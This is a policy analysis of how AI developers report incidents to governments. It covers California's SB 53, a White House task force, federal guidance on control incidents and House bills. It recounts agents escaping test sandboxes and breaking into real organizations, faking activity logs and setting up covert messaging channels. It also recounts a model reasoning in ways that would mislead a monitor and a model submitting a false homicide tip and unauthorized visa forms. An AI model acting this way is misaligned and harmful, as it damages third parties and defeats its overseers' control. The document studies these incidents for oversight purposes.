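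The visible federal response began in September. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans for a Senate subcommittee investigation and asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The reports mentioned earlier, that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its probe of OpenAI and other developers, came at the end of September. Neither step depended on private notice, since the attack had been public for weeks.

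California went further when Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities.

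The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of autonomous agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested that claim, and some of the cases may have been trivial. If the numbers are right, California's investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. A subpoena is much more powerful than any tool SB 53 gives Cal OES.

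### The intrusions during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off, and broke into a real organization's systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

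On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and tried to notify the three victims. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July while still trying to reach the third.

That is quick compared with the other cases, and Anthropic deserves some credit for looking. But the victims had gone without a warning for up to about three months, and they would probably have remained unaware if OpenAI's agents hadn't been caught. In one incident, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's list of those it told includes the victims and the operators of a public software registry where a model had uploaded a malicious package, but no federal agency.

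Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran that package. One belonged to a security company that was among the three victims. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that it had notified "all affected parties", but it isn't clear whether that includes the owners of the other 14. CISA's ordinary work includes finding and warning such owners.

The September report also added a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January and had been missed in the July search. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

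Anthropic also changed its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it judged that the models had been reckless and had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way, and it said it should have avoided such strong claims earlier. An agency that received a report in July and no later correction would have been left with the more reassuring explanation.

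A government discovered one related incident in its own testing, so nobody had to notify it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 during that testing.

### Twenty visa applications and a false homicide tip

Anthropic's October disclosure covered behavior that did much less damage, but this time some of the organizations on the receiving end were government agencies.

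The largest known group of events involved the State Department. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there, as Hoefer describes. It filed one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 more in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. A State Department official told Axios that nobody had hacked or compromised the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

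The other case began at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch, but it left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

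The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. This seems to have been largely luck, since officials didn't explain why the system flagged it. A slightly more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on a real person.

Anthropic discovered its model's false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police department's statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October, briefed the White House by 9 October, and published its own report that evening.

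The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", counting both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it, and told the company to strengthen its safeguards. Police officials met company representatives after learning of the tip, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

Anthropic said the model had been "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The company had told Claude not to log in to websites, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A person given the same instructions would presumably have known not to invent evidence in a murder case, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible as an account of an ordinary mistake.

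Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases the company found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the intrusions it had reported in July and September. Anthropic said it had notified each agency involved. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the report didn't identify the State Department. The public learned about the visa applications through Axios.

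Anthropic's assessment of the harm looks right. Nobody received a visa and no detective followed the tip, whereas the earlier intrusions had exposed real credentials and data. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force still reacted strongly, probably partly because the government was one of the victims. It called the events an "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems and said incident notification was "not optional".

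Anthropic had at least one earlier opportunity to raise the matter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House for a meeting on AI on 29 September, the day after the company discovered the Philadelphia tip. Nothing public suggests that Amodei knew about the tip by then, and staff may still have been working out what had happened. But the company clearly had contacts in the federal government.

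### How long the notices took

The table gives the dates for all these cases. All of them are in 2026.

| | Hugging Face attack | Three Anthropic test intrusions | Fourth Anthropic test intrusion | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | January | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Developer's detection | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 24 July | August | Late September | 28 September |
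| Notice to victim | 20 July | 27 July for two victims, later for the third | By 9 September | 8 October | 7 October |
| Notice to government | Victim told law enforcement by 16 July. No known notice from OpenAI | No known notice | No known notice | State Department on 8 October, White House by 9 October | City police on 7 October, White House by 9 October |
| Publication | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | 9 September | 9 October | 9 October |
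| Event to detection | 9 days from the first compromise | Up to almost 4 months | About 7 months | About 1 to 5 months | 72 days |
| Detection to victim notice | Same day | 3 days for two victims | Less than 6 weeks | About 1 to 2 weeks | 9 days |

In nearly every case, the developer took much longer to find the problem than to tell the victim about it. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days to be told, and for the first 72 Anthropic didn't know there was anything to report. Hoefer similarly distinguishes when an incident happens from when a company detects it and when it gives notice.

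Reporting deadlines affect only the last stage. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Philadelphia tip from the day of its discovery, Anthropic would have had until 1 October, six days before it called. California's 15-day limit would have run until 13 October, so the call would have met it. Neither deadline would have made the company look for the tip sooner. A duty to monitor tests, or to search old records after another developer reports a similar failure, would do more to shorten the other 72 days.

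The table may also make the developers look better than they should, because it contains only incidents that became public. California's claim about OpenAI's undisclosed cases suggests there are others.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

None of these cases is known to have injured anyone or caused losses close to $1 billion, so the only item in SB 53's definition that could apply is the one on a model that deceives its developer.

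The **Hugging Face** incident is the closest case. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and within two days of OpenAI rebuilding the compromised server, they had set up a new way to leave each other messages. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but that exclusion may not apply because this test was designed to elicit hacking.

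Whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is a harder question. One can reasonably argue that it did, because agents that can break into a company's production systems without human direction might do catastrophic damage if they reached a hospital network or a power utility. OpenAI could answer that these agents were looking for test answers, and that their conduct didn't materially increase the likelihood of a disaster on the scale SB 53 requires.

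If the deception item had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the attack. A Cal OES official told the state hearing six days later that the attack fell below the threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that reached the same conclusion. The state's reading is probably safer, but the wording is loose enough that a court could disagree.

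Anthropic's test intrusions are less likely to trigger a duty to report. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of their actions. There was weak evidence that Mythos 5's stated belief in a simulation didn't match its internal state, and Anthropic found that the model's reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems. A determined lawyer could argue from this that the model was deceptive, but would still have to show that it was deceiving Anthropic to get around controls, and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

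The October cases don't come close to meeting the law's test. The Philadelphia tip was deceptive, but the model deceived the police, and the law's test is whether it deceived its developer. Haiku is also the small model in Anthropic's range, so Anthropic may have trained it with less computing power than the law's threshold. The visa applications went to the wrong website but, as far as is known, didn't mislead Anthropic.

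Cal OES could therefore have received no report of any of these events without any company having broken the law. Hugging Face may have filed a report as a member of the public, or the developers may have told Cal OES voluntarily. The reports are confidential, so nobody outside the state government can rule this out. But if Cal OES received nothing, it had nothing to forward to the federal government, and its first annual summary could record zero critical safety incidents in a year when White House officials called incident notification a "critical national security obligation".

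New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, wouldn't change the result because its list of incidents is nearly the same as California's. If California's definition also covered loss of control without injury, it would include the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's test intrusions. It still might not cover the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic's instructions hadn't forbidden form submissions, so the company could argue that it had instructed the model poorly but hadn't lost control of it.

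CIRCIA might have come closer to giving the federal government an early warning, because OpenAI's own systems were affected in July. Under CIRCIA, a covered company has 72 hours to report substantial unauthorized access to its systems. If the rule had been in force and covered OpenAI, the server compromise that its staff found on 5 July could have been reportable to CISA by 8 July, three days before the agents first got into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have argued that the effect wasn't substantial or that the incident was only a malfunction. Even if it had filed, CISA would have needed to realize that the intruder was a model still being tested.

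### The warning about cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic have also told the government about a research finding that wasn't an incident. Their AI research had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data and communications. The warning became public in early December 2026. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relayed a New York Times story that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

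The companies responded on 5 December 2026 with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause. They also maintain that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

The companies were warning the government about what someone might do with a discovery, which is closer to how security researchers privately report a software flaw than to incident reporting. SB 53 has no category for this kind of notice, because no model had escaped or broken into anything. The warning was also easier to deliver than Anthropic's message to the Philadelphia police, because neither company had to admit that its model had done something wrong.

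## Did the White House create a federal channel in October 2026?

In October 2026, the White House told AI companies to report incidents and put a Pentagon official in charge of building a system to receive the reports. The White House cited no statute for the demand, and by early December there was no public sign of the system. Developers that want to report can contact the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, as Anthropic did on 9 October. Ignoring the demand does not by itself break any federal law.

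### The September accord

On 29 September, ten days before the demand, President Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord recommends for frontier models. The company monitors its models, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

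News of a failure therefore goes to the company's own directors. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a promise to notify the government. The accord has no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

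Scott Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office and helps lead the Force, defended this approach in an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). He argued that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards have serious enough consequences under securities law to rival traditional government oversight.

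Shareholders can sue a public company that hides a serious problem. But Basu reported that OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, so this pressure is weaker there. A company director who learns that a model has escaped also can't get a search warrant or warn hospitals around the country.

### From a task force to a reporting system

Trump announced the Force on Sunday, 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Kupor, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force's stated job was to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organizations and other groups. Stan pointed out that it had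 no statutory authority and no budget.

Five days later, Anthropic told the Force about the visa applications and the other events it had found in late September. The Force's leaders replied the same day with the "not optional" statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full. The leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and must repair any harm. They added that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

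The statement leaves out most of what a reporting rule needs. It doesn't define an incident or name an office to receive the reports, and its only deadline is "immediately". Without a definition, a company could reasonably wonder whether it must report even minor errors, such as an agent visiting the wrong website.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day window, to about 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which could easily include incidents.

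Michael's job is to build the reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes its purpose as early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. People jailbreak chatbots constantly, so the system will fill up with trivial cases unless Michael sets some threshold of seriousness. The White House's account of the first meeting, which Stan cites from Bloomberg, mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

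Nobody appears to have announced a form, a portal or a telephone number since then. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion piece for The Hill that Yang reposted on 3 December, still listed incident reporting among the subjects on which the Force would reportedly make recommendations. Michael may have made private arrangements with a few large laboratories, but a smaller developer would still have to work out whom to call.

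### The October guidance on control incidents

The day after the Force's first meeting, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI, published guidance on handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the sealed environments in which companies test models. Johnson also reported that many of the companies' own researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes like those disclosed over the summer.

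NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence. 6. Mitigating the activity and shutting it down |
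| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Sharing information publicly |

All ten practices are voluntary, including practice 9, "Notify Government". Three federal agencies thus recommended notification a week after the Force's leaders had called it "not optional". In its press release on 20 October, the NSA (2026) said it and the other agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices.

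Some of the preparation would make a later notice more useful. Companies should decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, run drills that include reporting, and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Hugging Face couldn't have used such a channel when it discovered the July attack, because it didn't know whose agents had broken in. But a victim that recognized the developer's servers in its logs would know where to send the evidence.

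The guidance's definitions may turn out to be its most valuable part. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit limits set by their operator. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The event doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

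A near-miss is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but doesn't become one. For example, an agent might discover an unguarded internet connection, and engineers might close it before the agent uses it. SB 53 covers very few near-misses.

Under these definitions, several of the 2026 cases would have fallen within a reporting system much earlier. The takeover of OpenAI's internal server, days before the attack on Hugging Face, was probably already a control incident. The visa applications and the false homicide tip probably qualify too, because the agencies list unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident. Inventing evidence in a murder case would breach an implicit limit, whatever the written instructions allowed. The company could still argue that a tip that looked blank was not "significant".

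The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which an information system is the target. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems. A reporting rule built on this distinction could fill the gap CIRCIA leaves when a developer's model harms someone else's systems.

However, the definition excludes an agent that acts on an adversary's instructions. Neither the Chinese hacking campaign that used Claude in 2025 nor an outsider's theft of model weights would therefore count as a control incident. Michael's system is supposed to cover breaches and jailbreaks, so it would probably include both cases. Unless someone reconciles the two projects, a developer might need one definition of an incident for the Force and another for the guidance.

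The NSA added to the confusion by describing control incidents in its press release as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The full guidance doesn't require an external impact, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting an escape contained within its own network would prefer the press release's description.

The agencies acknowledge that some practices may apply only to more serious incidents, but they leave a common system for scoring severity to future work. Until they produce one, each company can set its own scale. If the researchers' estimates of thousands of escapes are right, companies will decide for themselves which few are serious enough to report to the government.

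### What law supports the demand?

Curi and colleagues described officials as "now mandating" that companies disclose and correct incidents. A legal mandate ordinarily needs a source of authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), for example, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's wartime seizure of steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power.

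The Force's leaders cited no statute. They relied on national security, the government's responsibility to protect its own systems, and a "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured with the frontier laboratories. The memorandum is probably the September accord. If so, it is weak support, because the accord is a moral commitment to report to company boards, and Microsoft and Amazon haven't made that commitment.

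The leaders also didn't state a penalty for failing to report, as Curi and colleagues noted. Without a statute, the government can't fine a company simply for staying silent, so silence is generally safe unless another law requires disclosure. Reporting carries a legal risk, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important can be a crime. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to say less.

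Of the four leaders, Ferguson has the most useful legal power through his agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file reports and answer questions in writing, and courts can enforce those orders. The FTC used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. It could plausibly order the main developers to list every control incident since January.

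Such an order would suit the Force's approach, since Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that the Force was focusing on existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. But an FTC order is better for learning about past incidents than for receiving warnings at any hour. It would also have to fit the agency's work on consumer protection and competition.

The agency Ferguson heads is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over the escaped agents, as Stan reported. If one of them reports an incident to the Force, its report goes to a group whose leaders include Ferguson. Its lawyers would probably want to review every sentence first, which would make it hard to report "immediately".

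The Paperwork Reduction Act could also apply to Michael. Before a federal agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies, it normally has to invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office. This applies to voluntary forms as well as compulsory ones, so a standard form for the whole industry would normally leave a public record. If the agency skips these steps, the law protects companies from penalties for ignoring the form. There are exceptions, including one for intelligence activities, and a system for only the few largest developers might fall below the threshold of ten.

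### Export controls and federal contracts

The administration can still put heavy pressure on a company that doesn't cooperate. Michael promised to use "a range of executive tools including export controls" against such companies, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

The threat is credible because the Commerce Department has already imposed controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A license requirement can stop a developer from serving foreign customers. It can also restrict access by foreign employees in the United States, which would be very disruptive for a laboratory with many foreign researchers. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review, so a company would struggle to get a quick ruling against one.

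Michael can't impose these controls himself, because the Commerce Department administers them. They are also a poor way to punish late reporting. Export law is meant to serve national security and foreign policy, and cutting off a model's foreign customers would not help investigators learn how it had escaped.

The more basic weakness is that officials can punish a company for not reporting an incident only if they find out about it. Nobody in the federal government appears to have known where the 20 visa applications came from until Anthropic reported them. Threats might encourage a company to report an incident that will probably come out anyway, but they could discourage it from reporting one it thinks nobody else will discover.

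Of everything the administration could do without Congress, adding a reporting requirement to federal contracts seems the most likely to produce reliable reports. The Pentagon already uses contract clauses to make many of its suppliers report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It could write a similar clause for control incidents that names an office to receive the reports, sets a deadline and uses the guidance's definition. A company that signed such a contract would be legally required to report, and the Pentagon could end the contract or seek other remedies if it didn't. The clause would cover only companies that sell to the government, but those include several of the largest developers.

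### The 2023 reporting order

The administration could also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industries important to national defense. President Biden used it in an executive order of 30 October 2023 to require reports from AI developers.

That order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

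The 2023 order was legally much stronger than the Force's statement. It named a recipient and relied on a section of the Act that lets the president collect information about industry. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply with that section can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The Act also restricts disclosure of confidential information that companies supply, so a developer had a better idea of what would happen to its report.

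But a developer could have complied with Biden's order by describing its security measures and test results every few months. The order didn't explicitly require developers to tell the government when a model escaped, so it wasn't really an incident reporting system. The Force has asked for more useful information than the order did, but companies have less legal reason to provide it.

Trump could issue a new order that combined the two. Critics objected to Biden's order on the grounds that Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain military supplies and understand the industries that make them, not to supervise software. A new order would face the same objection, which no court settled before the revocation. An order for immediate incident alerts would stretch the Act further than one for a periodic survey. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so any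 new order would depend on the relevant section being in force.

### Is the Force a federal recipient?

The Force has already received a report from Anthropic and responded the same day. Its leaders supervise or have easy access to intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the FTC. That's valuable when a model has escaped, because no single agency is clearly responsible for that problem. The Force could decide within an hour whether to involve the FBI, CISA or the testing center.

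The demand is also broader than the state laws. It applies to all AI companies and requires reports even when no one has died. Many companies will comply whether or not a court could force them to, because they want export licenses and government business, and a developer dealing with a serious incident would be unwise to refuse a call from Clayton.

All this depends on the people now in charge, because no statute requires the Force to read a report, pass it to an agency that can act, or keep a record of what happened. Kupor suggested to Curi that the Force might eventually recommend dividing AI oversight among several agencies, in which case today's contact could become the wrong one. When the engineers in the earlier example find the copied model on 1 March 2027, the Force's 120 days will have ended more than two weeks earlier, and it isn't clear who will answer its calls.

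It is also uncertain whether reports would stay confidential. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a White House task force that advised the president was not an agency covered by FOIA. The Force might be able to rely on that decision to keep a report from the public. If Michael's system stored its copies at the Pentagon, FOIA would apply to them, and the Pentagon could withhold them only if an exemption covered them. A developer that sent technical indicators straight to the Force instead of through CISA's channel could also lose the protection against lawsuits that the 2015 cyber information-sharing law provides.

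A later president could end the arrangement more easily than Trump ended Biden's, because there may be no order to revoke. A court is less likely to strike down the demand itself, because judges usually want to see a concrete legal consequence before they will review an official statement, and this one has none so far. If the government punished a company for failing to report, the company could challenge the punishment and ask which law it had broken, and the administration would need a much stronger legal basis than the accord.

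For now, the Force is best described as a powerful contact point, not a full federal recipient, because no law names it and it has no duty to handle what it receives.

### The place of the states

The Force's leaders mentioned the states once in their statement, when they told companies to cooperate with "federal and state law enforcement authorities". That phrase includes California's Attorney General but doesn't clearly include Cal OES or the new office at DFS, since neither is mainly a law enforcement body.

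SB 53 would let Cal OES forward an incident report to the Force, because the Force is part of the federal government. Nothing public suggests that the Force would have to tell California about reports it receives directly. A developer could inform the Force within an hour and, if the incident fell below SB 53's threshold, never tell Cal OES. State officials would then have to rely on any account the company published.

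California could accept a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules only if the federal standards were at least substantially equivalent. The October guidance probably wouldn't qualify on its own because its definition of a control incident leaves out theft of model weights by outsiders, which SB 53 partly covers.

State law may still make the guidance partly enforceable. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company incorporates national standards. If a developer committed to practice 9 in its framework and later hid a control incident from the government, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow the framework, even though the developer had broken no federal reporting law.

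## What federal reporting duty would the bills in Congress create?

Three House bills from the summer of 2026 would require AI developers to report incidents to a federal agency. Under two of the bills, reports would go to the Commerce Department. Under the third, they would go to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. None has become law, and all three will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. None would require the agency receiving a report to tell the FBI, which is probably the agency best able to get an escaped model off someone else's servers.

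### How the bills compare

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the earliest bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in the House on 25 June. Two more House bills followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Moran as co-sponsor. In the Senate, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a voluntary channel in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*.

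| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Secure AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and date | H.R. 9925, 23 July 2026 | H.R. 9477, 25 June 2026 | House bill, 23 July 2026 | Senate bill, July 2026 |
| Who reports | Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers that Commerce designates by regulation | Companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Anyone who chooses to |
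| Triggers | Weight theft, catastrophic harm, loss of control, serious deception of the developer | Evasion of control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Resisting shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Not during structured testing | Events that materially increase safety or security risks |
| Deadline | 72 hours. 24 hours, to law enforcement, if life is at imminent risk | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 15 days | None |
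| Recipient | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA's director | NIST, in coordination with CISA |
| Powers | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | Subpoenas and inspection of records, but no shutdown orders | Shutdown orders, subpoenas, audits | None to compel answers or stop a model |
| Onward sharing | State attorneys general may opt in | Optional with other agencies, mandatory with leaders of Congress | No clause on other agencies | Anonymized public database |
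| Confidentiality | Need-to-know access, but no express FOIA exemption for incident reports | FOIA exemption, limits on use in court and enforcement | FOIA exemption | FOIA exemption |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million a day | $2 million a day | $2 million a day | None |
| State reporting duties | Would end | Would continue | Would continue | Would continue |

None of the bills has come close to passing. The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Moran's bill went to the same committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

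### The FRONTIER Act

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act is close to a federal version of SB 53. It uses the same four categories of critical safety incident, but would count weight theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. So a developer would have to tell the government if a foreign intelligence service had copied its model's weights.

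The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have sent incident reports to the Commerce Department's testing center within 15 days. Roll Call reported that it would also have authorized $100 million a year for the center for three years, after which the center's authority would have ended. The FRONTIER Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends the reports to a new Under Secretary, whose authority does not expire. However, it authorizes no particular sum for the new office beyond fees for registering large developers.

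Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, called the escape of OpenAI's agents "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Federal officials would know what had happened, though the reports would still be confidential and the annual summary for Congress and the President would leave out names.

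The bill's incident reporting duty, and its penalty for failing to report, apply to any company that has trained a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. Another sponsor, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, said the bill applied only to a handful of the most powerful developers, which fairly describes its audit rules but not its reporting duty. The duty's broad coverage seems right, because a small laboratory can lose control of a model as easily as a large one, and SB 53 sets no penalty for a small laboratory that fails to report an incident.

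The bill doesn't define "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a separate policy framework, warned that there is no agreed way to evaluate it. A developer could easily argue that an agent on the wrong website was faulty rather than out of control. The Under Secretary could issue guidance on the term, but the bill doesn't require it.

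If a report revealed an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model's development or use. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. After an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

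Commerce could use this power only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk on SB 53's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, approved of the faster reporting but objected that the government could see a lot and "still only act on large events". The high threshold has a reasonable purpose, since an order could take away a product that millions of people depend on. But stolen weights might not meet it until someone used them, and by then an order against the developer would be too late.

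A more obvious flaw is that Commerce might never hear about the most urgent incidents. Under the emergency reporting rule, a developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72-hour duty to tell Commerce applies "except as provided" in that rule, so a company could conclude that a call to the local police replaces the report to Commerce. Adding a sentence that requires both reports would remove the doubt.

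The bill's confidentiality provisions also need improvement. The bill expressly exempts outside assessors' reports from FOIA, but for incident reports it only requires the Under Secretary to limit access to people with a specific need to know. FOIA exempts records that other statutes protect from disclosure, but a statute enacted since 2009 generally has to cite the relevant paragraph of FOIA to qualify. The incident-report clause has no such citation, so a developer might have to argue that its report was confidential commercial information.

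### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill would cover the widest range of events. A designated developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these had occurred:

- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at it, or an attempt by the model to copy them out;
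- an ability to give serious help with cyberattacks on important systems;
- an ability, without prompting, to greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for national security or public safety;
- an ability to give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a near miss involving any of these, if the developer avoided serious harm only by luck or because of someone else's actions;
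- anything else that Commerce adds by regulation.

The near-miss category is especially useful. If a model tried to send its weights to an outside server and failed only because the server was down, there would be no damage. But the developer's safeguards would have failed, and another company might have the same weakness. The bill excludes cases where the developer's own controls prevented the incident, which should keep out many routine events.

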